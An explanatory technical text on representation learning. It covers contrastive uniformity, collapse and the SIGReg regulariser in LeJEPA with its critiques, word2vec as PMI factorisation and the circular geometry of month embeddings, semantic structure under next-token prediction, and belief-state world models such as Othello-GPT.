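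Wang and Isola trained small networks to map CIFAR-10 photographs to points on a circle so that they could see the geometry directly. The contrastive network spread the photographs more evenly than a network trained on labels or an untrained one, and it kept positive pairs close together. In larger experiments on images and text, training directly on alignment plus uniformity gave features at least as good as those from the contrastive loss. The two properties cannot both be perfect on a finite dataset, because perfect alignment gives every view of an image the same embedding, and the resulting finite set of points cannot cover a sphere evenly.

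### Predicting embeddings without negatives

Contrastive methods often use many negatives, 65,536 in one well-known system. Joint-embedding prediction uses none. The network predicts the embedding of one view from the embedding of another, sometimes through a small additional network called a predictor. Since it doesn't have to reproduce pixels, it can ignore detail that no other view could reveal. But the task is still to match embeddings, so the network can solve it by producing the same embedding for every input.

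Earlier methods combined several safeguards against collapse. Many take the prediction target from a "teacher", a slowly updated average of the network being trained, and send no gradient through that target (a stop-gradient). VICReg (2022) instead penalises embedding coordinates that vary too little or correlate with one another. In *LeJEPA*, Balestriero and LeCun (2025) compare designing such safeguards to playing Whac-A-Mole. They note that earlier research had shown that the predictor and teacher serve mainly to prevent collapse. Without them, those methods collapse and accuracy falls to chance. Variance and correlation also don't fully describe a distribution. For example, points in the shape of an X can have unit variance and zero correlation while leaving most of the plane empty.

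### The argument for a Gaussian

LeJEPA replaces these safeguards with a single regulariser that pushes the embeddings towards an isotropic Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud centred on zero with the same spread in every direction. Balestriero and LeCun chose this distribution because they concluded that it would best serve a later task that is unknown during training.

The argument starts by comparing linear probes on two embeddings that contain the same two features and have the same total variance. One embedding has variance 1 in both directions, and the other has 1.9 in one direction and 0.1 in the other. A probe with a penalty on squared weights shrinks the signal in a direction of variance s by a factor s/(s + λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty per example. With λ = 0.1, the even embedding keeps 91% of the signal in both directions. The uneven one keeps 95% in its strong direction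 but only 50% in its weak one, so the probe does much worse on a task that depends on the weak direction. Without the penalty, noise in the probe's weights is proportional to the sum of 1/s over the two directions, which is 2 for the even embedding and 10.5 for the uneven one.

Equal variance does not determine the shape of the embedding distribution. To choose a shape, Balestriero and LeCun analyse predictors that average the labels of nearby examples. Where the density of embeddings changes steeply, more of those neighbours lie on the denser side, which biases the average. They prove that, among distributions with a given overall variance, the isotropic Gaussian minimises the worst-case bias.

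The best embedding distribution depends on which distributions and tasks the proof allows. Nicollier, Dunitz and colleagues (2026), in *SPHERE-JEPA*, repeated the worst-case analysis but also allowed embeddings that lie on a curved surface. The optimum became an even spread over a sphere, which is Wang and Isola's uniformity. Under their conditions, the leading term of the worst-case bias for nearest neighbours grows without limit for any smooth density that fills the whole space, including a Gaussian. Switching LeJEPA's target from a Gaussian to the sphere raised linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet by 1.8 percentage points. The two targets are fairly similar in high dimensions, where nearly all of a Gaussian's mass lies in a thin spherical shell.

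Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, give a separate argument for the Gaussian. Suppose independent Gaussian hidden variables, such as an object's position and lighting, generate the data, and each has correlation ρ between two views. An embedding coordinate that is linear in the hidden variables also has correlation ρ between views. A purely quadratic coordinate has correlation ρ² and a purely cubic one ρ³, which are 0.81 and 0.73 when ρ = 0.9. For embeddings of fixed variance, matching views means maximising correlation, so the best embedding is linear in the hidden variables. If it also has equal variance in every direction, it recovers them up to a rotation or reflection.

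Klindt and colleagues prove that, within the class of worlds they consider, this guarantee holds only if the hidden variables are Gaussian. The theorem applies to the optimum and assumes that training has already given the embeddings their target distribution.

### SIGReg, step by step

The regulariser that is supposed to achieve this is called SIGReg, short for sketched isotropic Gaussian regularisation. It relies on the Cramér–Wold theorem, by which a cloud of points is an isotropic Gaussian exactly when its projection onto every line through the origin is a standard bell curve. Testing every line is impossible, so SIGReg samples some. For a batch of N embeddings zₙ, each training step does the following:

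1. Draw random directions a of length 1. Balestriero and LeCun recommend about 1,024, redrawn at every step.
2. Project each embedding onto each direction, which gives N numbers a·zₙ per direction.
3. For each direction, compute the empirical characteristic function φ̂(t) = (1/N) Σₙ exp(i t a·zₙ) at 17 values of t between −5 and 5. This function describes the whole distribution of the projected numbers, as a Fourier transform describes a signal.
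4. Measure the gap from exp(−t²/2), the characteristic function of a standard bell curve, as T(a) = N ∫ |φ̂(t) − exp(−t²/2)|² w(t) dt. The weight w(t) is itself bell-shaped, so values of t near zero count most. Statisticians know this quantity as the Epps–Pulley test.
5. Average T(a) over the directions.

The full objective is (1 − λ) times the matching loss plus λ times SIGReg, where λ is now the weight on SIGReg. Balestriero and LeCun suggest starting with λ = 0.05. With the weight exp(−t²/2) that their code uses, a batch of 256 embeddings drawn from a true isotropic Gaussian has an expected SIGReg of about 1.06. If all 256 embeddings are zero, SIGReg is about 105. The matching loss is then zero, but the large SIGReg term keeps the full objective above its minimum.

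About 50 architectures from eight families trained with LeJEPA without collapsing, and they reached between 91.5% and 95% accuracy on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. On full ImageNet, a linear probe on a frozen ViT-H/14, a large vision transformer, reached 79%. I-JEPA, an earlier joint-embedding method with a teacher, reached 79.3% with the same architecture, so LeJEPA's main advantage is simplicity rather than accuracy. Across many training settings, LeJEPA's loss had a rank correlation of about 85% with accuracy on the later task.

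A loss can penalize collapse heavily and still provide little gradient to escape it. When every embedding is zero, SIGReg's gradient is exactly zero, because φ̂(t) is then an average of cosines at their peak, where their slope is zero. Wu, Balestriero and Levine (2026) simulated the approach to collapse in *VISReg* and found that the gradient fades as the embeddings contract, which is when it is most needed. Their replacement, VISReg, handles scale and shape separately. For scale, it adds a penalty of (1 − σ)² for each coordinate with standard deviation σ, and the slope of this penalty approaches −2 as σ approaches zero. For shape, it rescales the embeddings and compares their sorted projections with those of a bell curve.

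### Do the embeddings become Gaussian?

Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, argue that SIGReg fails to produce the isotropic features it targets, and that isotropy is the wrong target. To test the regulariser, they confined batches of 256 embeddings to a subspace and used gradient descent to move the points within it to minimise SIGReg. They then applied the Epps–Pulley test to these batches, with a threshold that wrongly rejects 5% of true 64-dimensional Gaussian samples. Every batch that spanned 48 dimensions passed, as did 90% of those that spanned only 32.

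Sampling noise explains much of this. In a true Gaussian batch of 256, the variance measured along a random direction has a standard deviation of about 0.09. In a cloud that fills only 48 of 64 dimensions, the true variance differs between directions by a similar amount, about 0.10. Having SIGReg sample more directions does not help, because it changes neither number. Larger batches do help, and with 1,024 embeddings the test rejected the 48-dimensional batches. The problem worsens as embeddings get wider. At 256 dimensions and the same batch size, the test accepted a batch in which three-quarters of the dimensions had collapsed.

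These batches were built to pass, so they show what SIGReg permits rather than what training produces. Das and Chaudhari therefore also measured a trained network's embeddings with the participation ratio,

PR = (Σₖ sₖ)² / Σₖ sₖ²,

where the sₖ are the variances along the cloud's principal directions. It counts the dimensions in effective use, so it equals 64 if all 64 variances are equal and 32 if half are equal and the rest are zero. For a network trained with SIGReg on a set of small photographs, the ratio was 22.6 after 40 epochs (passes through the data) and about 40 after 200. That is far from complete collapse, but also well short of isotropic. Kulczykowski and Łabędzki's molecular embeddings had 128 dimensions, and their usefulness for prediction levelled off at about 16 to 32. This could be a sign of the same weakness, or the prediction tasks may simply have needed no more.

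Another objection concerns the matching loss, which pulls against a Gaussian target. Write each embedding as a length ρ times a direction, and let Dᵢ measure how much the directions of image i's views disagree. If all views of an image have the same length, the matching loss is proportional to

Σᵢ ρᵢ² Dᵢ.

Suppose two images have disagreements of 0.1 and 0.4, and the available lengths are 1 and 2. Giving the shorter length to the second image produces a matching loss of 2² × 0.1 + 1² × 0.4 = 0.8. The opposite assignment produces 1² × 0.1 + 2² × 0.4 = 1.7. Swapping the lengths doesn't change their overall distribution, so training can reduce the matching loss by giving shorter embeddings to images whose views disagree more. These images are typically ambiguous and lie between classes, so length comes to depend on direction, whereas the two are independent in an isotropic Gaussian.

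Trained LeJEPA networks show this dependence. Among photographs of black-footed ferrets, embeddings that pointed away from the centre of the class were shorter than typical ones. To test whether the dependence is useful, Das and Chaudhari split the Gaussian target into three requirements: the right distribution of lengths, evenly spread directions, and independence between the two. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, SIGReg reached 78.9% accuracy. A regulariser that enforced the Gaussian more faithfully, by imposing all three requirements, reached 80.0%, and dropping the independence requirement raised accuracy to 81.0%.

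Das and Chaudhari's remaining objection is that Balestriero and LeCun's proof covers the worst case over tasks, and natural tasks are not adversarial. In the two-direction example, the uneven embedding is better for any task that depends on its strong direction. If most real tasks depend on such directions, equal variance lowers accuracy on them to raise it on rare ones. This is plausible, but their experiments do not test it directly. The regulariser without the independence requirement gave a participation ratio of 49 to 53 out of 64, closer to isotropic than SIGReg's, so the results support letting length depend on direction more than they support unequal variances.

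### PolarReg

PolarReg, the regulariser that Das and Chaudhari propose, keeps the requirements on lengths and directions but drops the one on independence. It sorts the lengths in a batch and compares each with the value expected at that rank for a Gaussian. It does the same with the dot products between the embedding directions of every pair of images. From these comparisons it computes a target for each embedding, then penalises the squared distance to that target. If both distributions match exactly, the average squared component of the embeddings along any direction is within 2/√d of 1, where d is the number of dimensions. At 256 dimensions the range is 0.88 to 1.12, so the embeddings cannot collapse.

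The table compares linear-probe accuracy for ViT-L, which is somewhat smaller than ViT-H. The last column shows accuracy on Cars, the dataset of car models that Kornblith and colleagues also used.

| Regulariser | Epochs | ImageNet (%) | Cars (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIGReg (LeJEPA) | 100 | 75.6 | 57.3 |
| VISReg | 100 | 75.6 | 66.8 |
| PolarReg | 100 | 77.2 | 66.3 |
| VISReg | 400 | 77.0 | 66.2 |
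| PolarReg | 400 | 78.8 | 67.9 |

PolarReg took 86 epochs to match the ImageNet accuracy that VISReg reached after 400, and it finished 1.8 points higher. The table has no 400-epoch run of LeJEPA for comparison. On a dataset of flowers, PolarReg did worse than LeJEPA after 100 epochs, scoring 86.2% compared with 91.2%, though its longer run reached 92.0%.

The freed lengths also carry information. In a smaller PolarReg network, the probe correctly classified 76.7% of all ImageNet test photographs, but 91.8% of the tenth whose embeddings were longest. An embedding's length can therefore serve as a confidence score, although no labels were used to train it as one.

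The LeJEPA group does not appear to have replied to these objections. VISReg, which Balestriero also co-wrote, had already conceded the fading gradient. *Rectified LpJEPA*, by Kuang, Dagade and colleagues including Balestriero and LeCun, argues that a Gaussian target favours dense embeddings, in which most coordinates are active, and replaces it with a target that allows many zeros.

### A correct optimum is not enough

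A loss term may not produce the structure it was designed for, even when that structure is its unique optimum. Whether training reaches the optimum depends on the gradient along the way, the other terms in the objective and the batch size. Kulczykowski and Łabędzki write that SIGReg makes collapse "impossible by construction", yet they avoid the common practice of gradually raising the learning rate at the start of training. In their experience, this would let the matching loss collapse the embeddings before SIGReg took effect.

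*Self-Supervised Collapse Prevention with Score-Based Entropy Maximization* (2026) proves that a similar gap exists for its own regulariser, which pushes embeddings to spread out. For a fixed total variance, the underlying objective has a single optimum, which uses every dimension. The practical update adds random noise to the embeddings to estimate which way to push them. If a dimension has collapsed exactly, each example still receives a push along it, but the pushes average to zero, so the dimension stays collapsed.

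Embeddings can also satisfy a regulariser while having the wrong structure. *H-JEPA* (2026), a paper on a system that learns from video to plan actions, describes a collapse in which every frame of a sequence gets the same embedding, while different sequences keep different ones. The system's version of SIGReg tests one time step at a time across many sequences. Those embeddings can form a perfect Gaussian even if they never change within a sequence, so the regulariser adds no penalty. Increasing the weight on SIGReg from run to run delayed the collapse but did not prevent it in any run.

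*The JEPA Paradox in Language* (2026) makes the same point about text. SIGReg constrains the overall distribution of embeddings, not their relation to the input. One can construct embeddings that approach an isotropic Gaussian even though a context's embedding retains almost no information about the embedding of the text to be predicted.

A regulariser can help even if it enforces its target imperfectly. *Stable Deep Reinforcement Learning via Isotropic Gaussian Representations* (2026) trained networks to play games and found that adding SIGReg improved average performance more than any other regulariser tested. VICReg, which encourages equal variance but not a Gaussian shape, improved performance in a similar number of games, but by less on average.

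## How predicting words turns text statistics into geometry

Contrastive learning resembles an older language-processing method, word2vec, which Mikolov and colleagues introduced in 2013. Word2vec learns a vector for every word by distinguishing pairs of words that occur near each other in real text from random pairs. Its vectors became famous for completing analogies. For example, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector close to "queen", although the loss has no term for analogies. Researchers can now calculate much of this geometry from counts of which words occur together, and the same calculation offers an explanation of why language models arrange the months of the year in a circle.

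### Word2vec as matrix factorisation

Word2vec stores two vectors per word, w for when the word is the centre of attention and c for when it is a neighbour. For each pair of nearby words in the text, it draws k random words as negatives. The loss is

L = −log s(w·c) − Σᵢ log s(−w·cᵢ⁻),

where s(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) turns a dot product into the probability that the pair is real. The gradient on each dot product is again predicted probability minus target.

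Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out which dot products minimise this loss. Let Pᵢ be the frequency of word i and Pᵢⱼ the frequency of the pair i, j among all nearby pairs. The pair turns up as a real example with frequency Pᵢⱼ and as a negative with frequency kPᵢPⱼ. Its share of the loss, as a function of its dot product x, is therefore

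−Pᵢⱼ log s(x) − kPᵢPⱼ log s(−x).

Setting the derivative to zero gives Pᵢⱼ s(−x) = kPᵢPⱼ s(x). Since s(x)/s(−x) = exp(x), the optimum is

x = log(Pᵢⱼ / PᵢPⱼ) − log k.

The first term is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two words. It is zero for words that occur together as often as they would by chance. For example, two words that each make up a thousandth of the text would form one pair in a million by chance. If they form four in a million, their PMI is log 4, or about 1.39. With one negative per real pair, this is also their best dot product.

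If the word vectors are the rows of a table W and the neighbour vectors are the rows of a table C, the product WCᵀ contains every dot product. Word2vec therefore factorises the PMI matrix, meaning that it approximates the matrix by a product of two narrow tables. An exact match would need far more dimensions than the few hundred that developers normally use for many thousands of words, and Levy and Goldberg's formula does not determine which approximation training finds. It is unlikely to be the ordinary least-squares fit, because PMI goes to minus infinity for words that never occur together, and a least-squares fit uses most of its capacity on such pairs.

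Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, got around this by simplifying the loss before solving it. For small x, log(1 + exp(−x)) is close to log 2 − x/2 + x²/8. With one negative per pair, and leaving out constants, each pair's share of the loss becomes

⅛ (Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)(x − M*ᵢⱼ)², with M*ᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ).

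M* measures, in normalised form, how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict. For the pair above it is 1.2, a little below the PMI. For words that never occur together it is −2, whereas the PMI is minus infinity. Karkada, Simon and colleagues also used a single table W for both roles and reweighted the pairs so that every squared error counts equally. This reweighting roughly matches word2vec's practice of discarding many occurrences of common words. The loss is then proportional to ‖WWᵀ − M*‖², the squared error summed over all pairs of words.

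This problem has a known solution in terms of eigenvectors. An eigenvector of a matrix is a list of numbers that the matrix only rescales, and the eigenvalue is the scaling factor. Each eigenvector of M* assigns one number to every word. In the notation of Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, M* = ΦΛΦᵀ, where the columns of Φ are the eigenvectors and Λ holds the eigenvalues λ. Coordinate m of word i's embedding is

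W(i, m) = Φ(i, m) √|λₘ|,

and an embedding with d dimensions keeps the d largest modes, as physicists call these patterns. Any rotation of the embeddings would do equally well, since the loss depends only on dot products.

To check the approximation, Karkada, Simon and colleagues trained 200-dimensional embeddings of 10,000 words on two billion tokens of Wikipedia. Word2vec embeddings completed 68.0% of a standard set of analogies, compared with 65.1% for embeddings from the simplified loss and 66.3% for those from factorising M* directly, without gradient descent. Factorising PMI directly gave 8.4%. Replacing the negative PMI values with zeros, a common fix, raised this to 50.6%.

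The simplified loss also has a predictable order of learning. Starting from small random embeddings, the variance along mode m grows along an S-shaped curve from its initial value v to λₘ, in a time of about

(1/λₘ) log(λₘ/v).

With v = 0.0001, a mode with eigenvalue 10 takes 1.15 units of time to learn, and a mode with eigenvalue 1 takes 9.2. The embeddings therefore acquire modes one after another, starting with the largest eigenvalue. On Wikipedia, the first three modes correspond to biography, government and geography, while modes around the hundredth have no obvious meaning. Stopping training early leaves the embeddings with fewer modes but does not change what the learned modes represent.

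### Directions for attributes, circles for the calendar

Analogies work when an attribute such as gender adds the same step to every word that has it. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, building on earlier work by Korchinski, show how text statistics could produce such a step. Suppose words that share an attribute occur together 1 + s times as often as they otherwise would, and words that differ in it 1 − s times as often. Let aᵢ be 1 if word i has the attribute and −1 if it does not. The attribute then adds

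log(1 + s aᵢaⱼ) = α + β aᵢaⱼ, with β = ½ log((1 + s)/(1 − s)),

to the PMI, where α is the same for every pair. The table of products aᵢaⱼ has a single eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue, which is the list of 1s and −1s itself. The attribute therefore takes up one direction in the embedding, with "king" and "man" on one side and "queen" and "woman" at the same distance on the other. If other attributes act independently, they take up directions of their own and leave this step unchanged.

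Real embeddings are noisier. Karkada, Simon and colleagues found that the differences between the embeddings of paired words, such as "went" and "going", share a component built from a few large modes but also vary in ways that look random. As embeddings gain modes, they first capture more of the shared component and later add mostly noise.

Months differ by degree rather than by a yes-or-no attribute. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues found that how often two months occur together in Wikipedia depends almost entirely on the interval between them. April and May, for example, occur together about as often as October and November. In the part of M* that covers the months, each row is therefore the previous row shifted by one place. This part is a circulant matrix, whose eigenvectors are always waves.

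The proof is short. Number the n months around the year, let C(q) be the entry for months q places apart, and multiply the matrix by the wave cos(θj), where θ is a whole multiple of 2π/n. The months q places before and after month i contribute

C(q)[cos(θ(i − q)) + cos(θ(i + q))] = 2C(q) cos(θq) cos(θi).

Each contribution is the original wave at month i times a number that does not depend on i. The sum over all intervals is too, so the matrix only rescales the wave. The same argument holds for sin(θj), with the same eigenvalue:

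λ = Σ_q C(q) cos(θq),

where q runs once around the year.

The four seasons are enough to show the result. Let the entry of M* be 1 for a season paired with itself, 0.4 for neighbouring seasons and 0 for opposite ones. The row for spring is then (1, 0.4, 0, 0.4), and the modes are as follows.

| Mode | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
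| Cosine | 0.707 | 0 | −0.707 | 0 | 1 |
| Sine | 0 | 0.707 | 0 | −0.707 | 1 |
| Alternating | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.2 |

Multiplying each row by the square root of its eigenvalue gives the embeddings. Spring becomes (0.671, 0.707, 0, 0.224) and summer (0.671, 0, 0.707, −0.224), and their dot product is 0.4, as it should be. The first coordinate is the same for every season, so subtracting the average embedding removes it. The two largest remaining modes put spring at (0.707, 0), summer at (0, 0.707), autumn at (−0.707, 0) and winter at (0, −0.707). These points lie in calendar order on a circle rather than an ellipse because the sine and cosine modes have equal eigenvalues. The alternating mode lifts spring and autumn slightly above the plane and pushes summer and winter below it. Three-dimensional plots of the twelve months have the same saddle shape.

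The once-a-year wave dominates because months further apart occur together less often. The numbers in the month matrix fall roughly exponentially with the number of months between them. If they fell by a factor of e every three months, the formula that Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues derive would give the twice-a-year wave 56% of the yearly wave's amplitude.

The same reasoning covers sequences that do not wrap around. The embeddings of historical years form an open, rippled curve. It has small kinks at the two world wars, which get so much coverage that the text statistics there no longer depend only on the interval between years. For the 48 contiguous US states, the largest modes vary slowly across the map. A linear probe can recover a date or a latitude from an embedding because a weighted sum of a few such slow waves approximates a straight line, and each additional wave improves the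 fit.

### The circle without the months

The theory concerns word embeddings, but Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues also found the predicted shapes in larger networks. They gave Gemma 2 2B, a Google language model with about two billion parameters, prompts such as "The month of the year is April" and recorded its activations at the last token. The months formed a circle, and their similarity matrix had the predicted bands. The theory predicts the shapes and relative sizes of the modes more accurately than their absolute scale.

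"May" is an exception because word embeddings hold one vector per word whatever the context, and its meaning as a verb pulls that vector off the circle. When the language model received only the month's name, "May" stayed out of place in every layer. With the full prompt, it moved towards its proper position from layer to layer, a correction that co-occurrence counts cannot explain.

More surprisingly, the months still formed a circle in the right order after Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues removed the direct evidence for it. They describe this as removing all sentences in which two months occur together, but they actually set every matrix entry for a pair of months to zero, the value for unrelated words. They then computed 1,000-dimensional embeddings for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The dot products between the months' embeddings stayed close to their values before the edit.

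The other words supply the missing information. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. Thousands of seasonal words contribute to the yearly wave, so its eigenvalue grows with their number, while the edit changes only 144 entries. With only 1,000 dimensions, the embeddings keep the large shared pattern and cannot also reproduce a small block of zeros that contradicts it. Ten seasonal words, together with the months, were enough to restore the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

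How a model uses a circular arrangement is a separate question from whether it has one. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), which first reported circles for days and months in language models, found that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use them for arithmetic such as counting forward from a weekday. It also reported that the circles represent time continuously, so a phrase about late Monday would lie partway between Monday and Tuesday.

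Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested the second claim on Llama-3.1-8B and found seven separate states arranged in a circle, one for each day of the week. When they moved an early-layer activation steadily around the circle, the model's later activations and output changed little near each day and rapidly between days. Clock times shifted a day's position in the expected direction, but by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Pushing the activation along the circle barely changed the hour the model predicted for a train, but an equally large push in a direction off the circle changed it by one or two hours.

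This fits the co-occurrence account, which predicts the positions of words but doesn't require anything to lie between them. When Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues treated each date, such as "January 1", as a single word, the 365 dates did fill in the curve.

### When every context has one answer

Word2vec can learn from co-occurrence because words repeat. A language model predicts the next token from all the preceding text, so it learns from pairs of a context and the token that follows. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, analyse this case with a matrix that has a column for each distinct context and a row for each token. An entry is 1 if the token ever follows the context in the training data and 0 otherwise. They then subtract each column's mean. Treating the context representations as free variables, as in the analysis of classifiers,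 they argue that long training makes the embeddings factorise the resulting matrix.

Contexts that share possible next words end up close together. In a toy dataset of sentences such as "The organism that grows roots is the tulip", the largest mode separated plants from animals, and the next separated mammals from other animals. The analysis assumes at least as many dimensions as tokens, but language models have fewer.

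The mechanism depends on the same context appearing with several continuations. Short contexts repeat, but a passage of a thousand words almost never does, so it has one observed next token and its column contains a single 1. After centring, the columns of any two contexts with different next tokens have the same dot product, −1/V for a vocabulary of V tokens. A context followed by "cup" is no closer to one followed by "vase" than to one followed by "yesterday". If long training factorises this matrix, it should erase similarities of meaning and leave only the equal spacing of neural collapse, yet the representations in real language models contain many such similarities.

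Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, studied this question using three synthetic languages in which every context is unique and has one target. The first has 800 samples and eight labels. Each sample has a unique ID, a shade of red or blue, and a variety of one of four shapes. The label combines the color and the shape, as in RED_CIRCLE. The loss treats RED_CIRCLE as equally different from RED_SQUARE and BLUE_STAR.

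They trained various sizes of transformer, the standard architecture for language models, for 10,000 passes through the data. At each stage they compared the last layer's similarity matrix with two idealised matrices. The semantic matrix counts shared attributes, so a red circle scores 2 with another red circle, 1 with a red square and 0 with a blue star. The label-only matrix gives 1 to pairs of samples with the same label and 0 to all other pairs.

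After 30 passes, the largest model's representations closely followed the semantic matrix, and for some models the correlation came near 1. By the end, the representations had moved towards the label-only matrix. The early match remained when Zhao and colleagues compared only samples with different labels, so it was not just a by-product of same-label samples clustering together.

The second language has a simple sentence template in which the classes of the subject and verb together determine the class of the object, and some verb classes are much more common than others. In the third, the relevant word depends on the sentence's tree structure. Learning went through the same stages in both languages, though in the third the semantic structure took longer to appear and remained faintly visible at the end.

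Shared parameters explain the early stage. Zhao and colleagues analyse a simplified network that adds up one vector per input feature and rescales the sum to length 1. When training adjusts the vector for "red" on a red circle, it also moves the representation of every red square. With 100 samples per label, the first gradient step moves a red circle towards the output weights of each label with a different strength: 201 for its own label, 100 for each of the four labels that share one attribute with it, and 0 for the other three. Each strength is 100 times the number of shared attributes, and the sample's own ID adds 1 for its own label. The free-feature analysis omits this effect because it lets every representation move independently.

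Later, the network can use the ID vectors to adjust each sample separately, and the loss is lowest when every representation points in the same direction as its label's weights. In the simplified network, this final state depends on rescaling to length 1. Without it, semantic structure remains even at the end of training.

On this account, the circle of months is part of the optimum that word2vec approaches, whereas semantic structure in the synthetic languages forms during training but is absent from the optimum. How much of that structure a network retains therefore depends on when training stops. Language models usually train on text with few repeats, so they may never reach the stage where they lose it. Training many times over on a small dataset seems more likely to reach that stage, although Zhao and colleagues did not test either case on real text.

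In the first language, larger models matched the semantic matrix more closely early in training, so semantic structure does not come from a shortage of dimensions. Larger models also moved further towards the label-only matrix. A shortage of dimensions can still help preserve semantic structure. In the third language, models with only 8 or 16 dimensions kept more of it to the end of training than wider models did. The label-only pattern was generally strongest near the output, and in the first language, semantic structure could persist in earlier layers after the last layer had lost most of it.

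The synthetic languages differ from real text in ways that could change the outcome. Each synthetic context is made unique by a meaningless ID, rather than by its content as in a long passage of real text. The networks also made only one prediction per sample, whereas a real language model predicts every token in a document. The first few tokens have short contexts that recur with different continuations. Zhao and colleagues raise the possibility that these short contexts give the model its initial semantic structure, which it then extends to longer ones. They also note that short contexts may be too small a share of the training data to matter.

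## When next-token prediction produces a model of the world

Word statistics can explain why the months form a circle, but a good prediction often depends on facts that the text never states. A transcript of a chess game lists only moves, yet the legal next moves depend on where the pieces stand. This suggests that a network that predicts well must keep track of the hidden state of the process that produced the text, because that state affects what comes next. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) quotes a strong version of this argument from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that produced it. Sceptics reply that a long list of surface correlations might predict just as well.

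### Belief states

A belief state is a summary of the past that holds everything useful for predicting the future. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), which proposes an objective that trains belief states directly, defines b as a belief state if

E[f(future) | b] = E[f(future) | history]

for every bounded function f of the future tokens. Once b is known, the rest of the history adds nothing.

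For example, suppose someone picks one of two coins at random and flips it repeatedly. Coin A lands heads with probability 0.9 and coin B with probability 0.5. The belief state is the probability that the coin is A, which starts at 0.5. After one head, Bayes' rule raises it to

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.64,

and the next flip is heads with probability 0.64 × 0.9 + 0.36 × 0.5 = 0.76, up from 0.70 before the first flip. If the next flip is tails instead, the belief in coin A drops to 0.26.

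The coin never changes, but most hidden states do. Let η be a row of probabilities, one for each hidden state, and let entry (i, j) of the table T⁽ˣ⁾ be the probability that a process in state i emits token x and moves to state j. After token x, the new belief is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**),

where **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator makes the new probabilities sum to 1. For the coins, the table for heads has 0.9 and 0.5 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

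### The gap in the argument

With the two coins, a network cannot predict the next flip correctly without the belief state, because the probability of heads is 0.5 plus 0.4 times the belief in coin A. In other processes, different belief states can give the same next-token prediction. Shai, Marzen and colleagues discuss a process that repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit, with the observer starting at an unknown point in the cycle. After the digits 01, the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the one after that is always 0. After 10, the next digit is also equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the one after that is 0 only a quarter of the time. Because the correct prediction for the next digit is the same after both histories, distinguishing them does not reduce the loss at the current position.

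A recurrent network has to preserve distinctions between inputs that later predictions will need, even when those distinctions don't affect the next token. It reads one token at a time and carries forward only a fixed-size hidden state, so it can't recover a distinction it has dropped. A transformer's attention layers let each position read from all earlier positions, so it could go back to the original tokens when the distinction starts to matter.

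Training can still lead a transformer to compute the distinction early. The total loss is a sum over positions, and when a later position reads from an earlier one, backpropagation carries the later error back to the earlier activations. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) use the term "pre-caching" for computing a feature at one position because later positions will need it. They contrast it with "breadcrumbs", features that help the current prediction and happen to help later ones too.

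"Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?" tests whether transformers compute some features only because later predictions will need them (pre-caching), or whether the features that help the current prediction also happen to help later ones (breadcrumbs). It uses myopic training, which blocks the gradients that run from later losses to earlier activations. In one artificial task, the target was sometimes a sum of sines of the previous ten inputs, so computing the sine of an input helped only with later targets. Ordinary two-layer transformers computed the sines in advance and reached losses between 0.003 and 0.096. Myopic ones had losses between 0.97 and 1.26, and always answering zero gives a loss of 1.26. On real text, myopic training raised the loss of small language models only slightly, which favours breadcrumbs, but the increase grew with model size and was no longer negligible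 at 2.8 billion parameters.

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) describes another route, called circuit sharing. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so if a feature improves the next prediction at position 40, training strengthens the weights that compute it. Those weights also run at position 10, where the feature may have no immediate use.

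### The Othello board

Othello is a board game in which players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 grid and flip any opposing discs they enclose. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received each game as a list of squares and was not given the board or the rules. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. The rate was still only 0.02% for a network trained without any games that began with one particular opening move out of the four possible, so memorised games cannot explain the result.

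Li and colleagues then trained probes to read the contents of each square from the activations. Linear probes for black, white or empty never got below a 20% error rate, not much better than on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer reached 1.7%, compared with about 26% on the untrained network. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, later found that linear probes could read the board if they labelled discs as the current player's or the opponent's. Those labels suit the task better because the legality of a move depends on whose discs it encloses, and the current player's colour alternates between turns.

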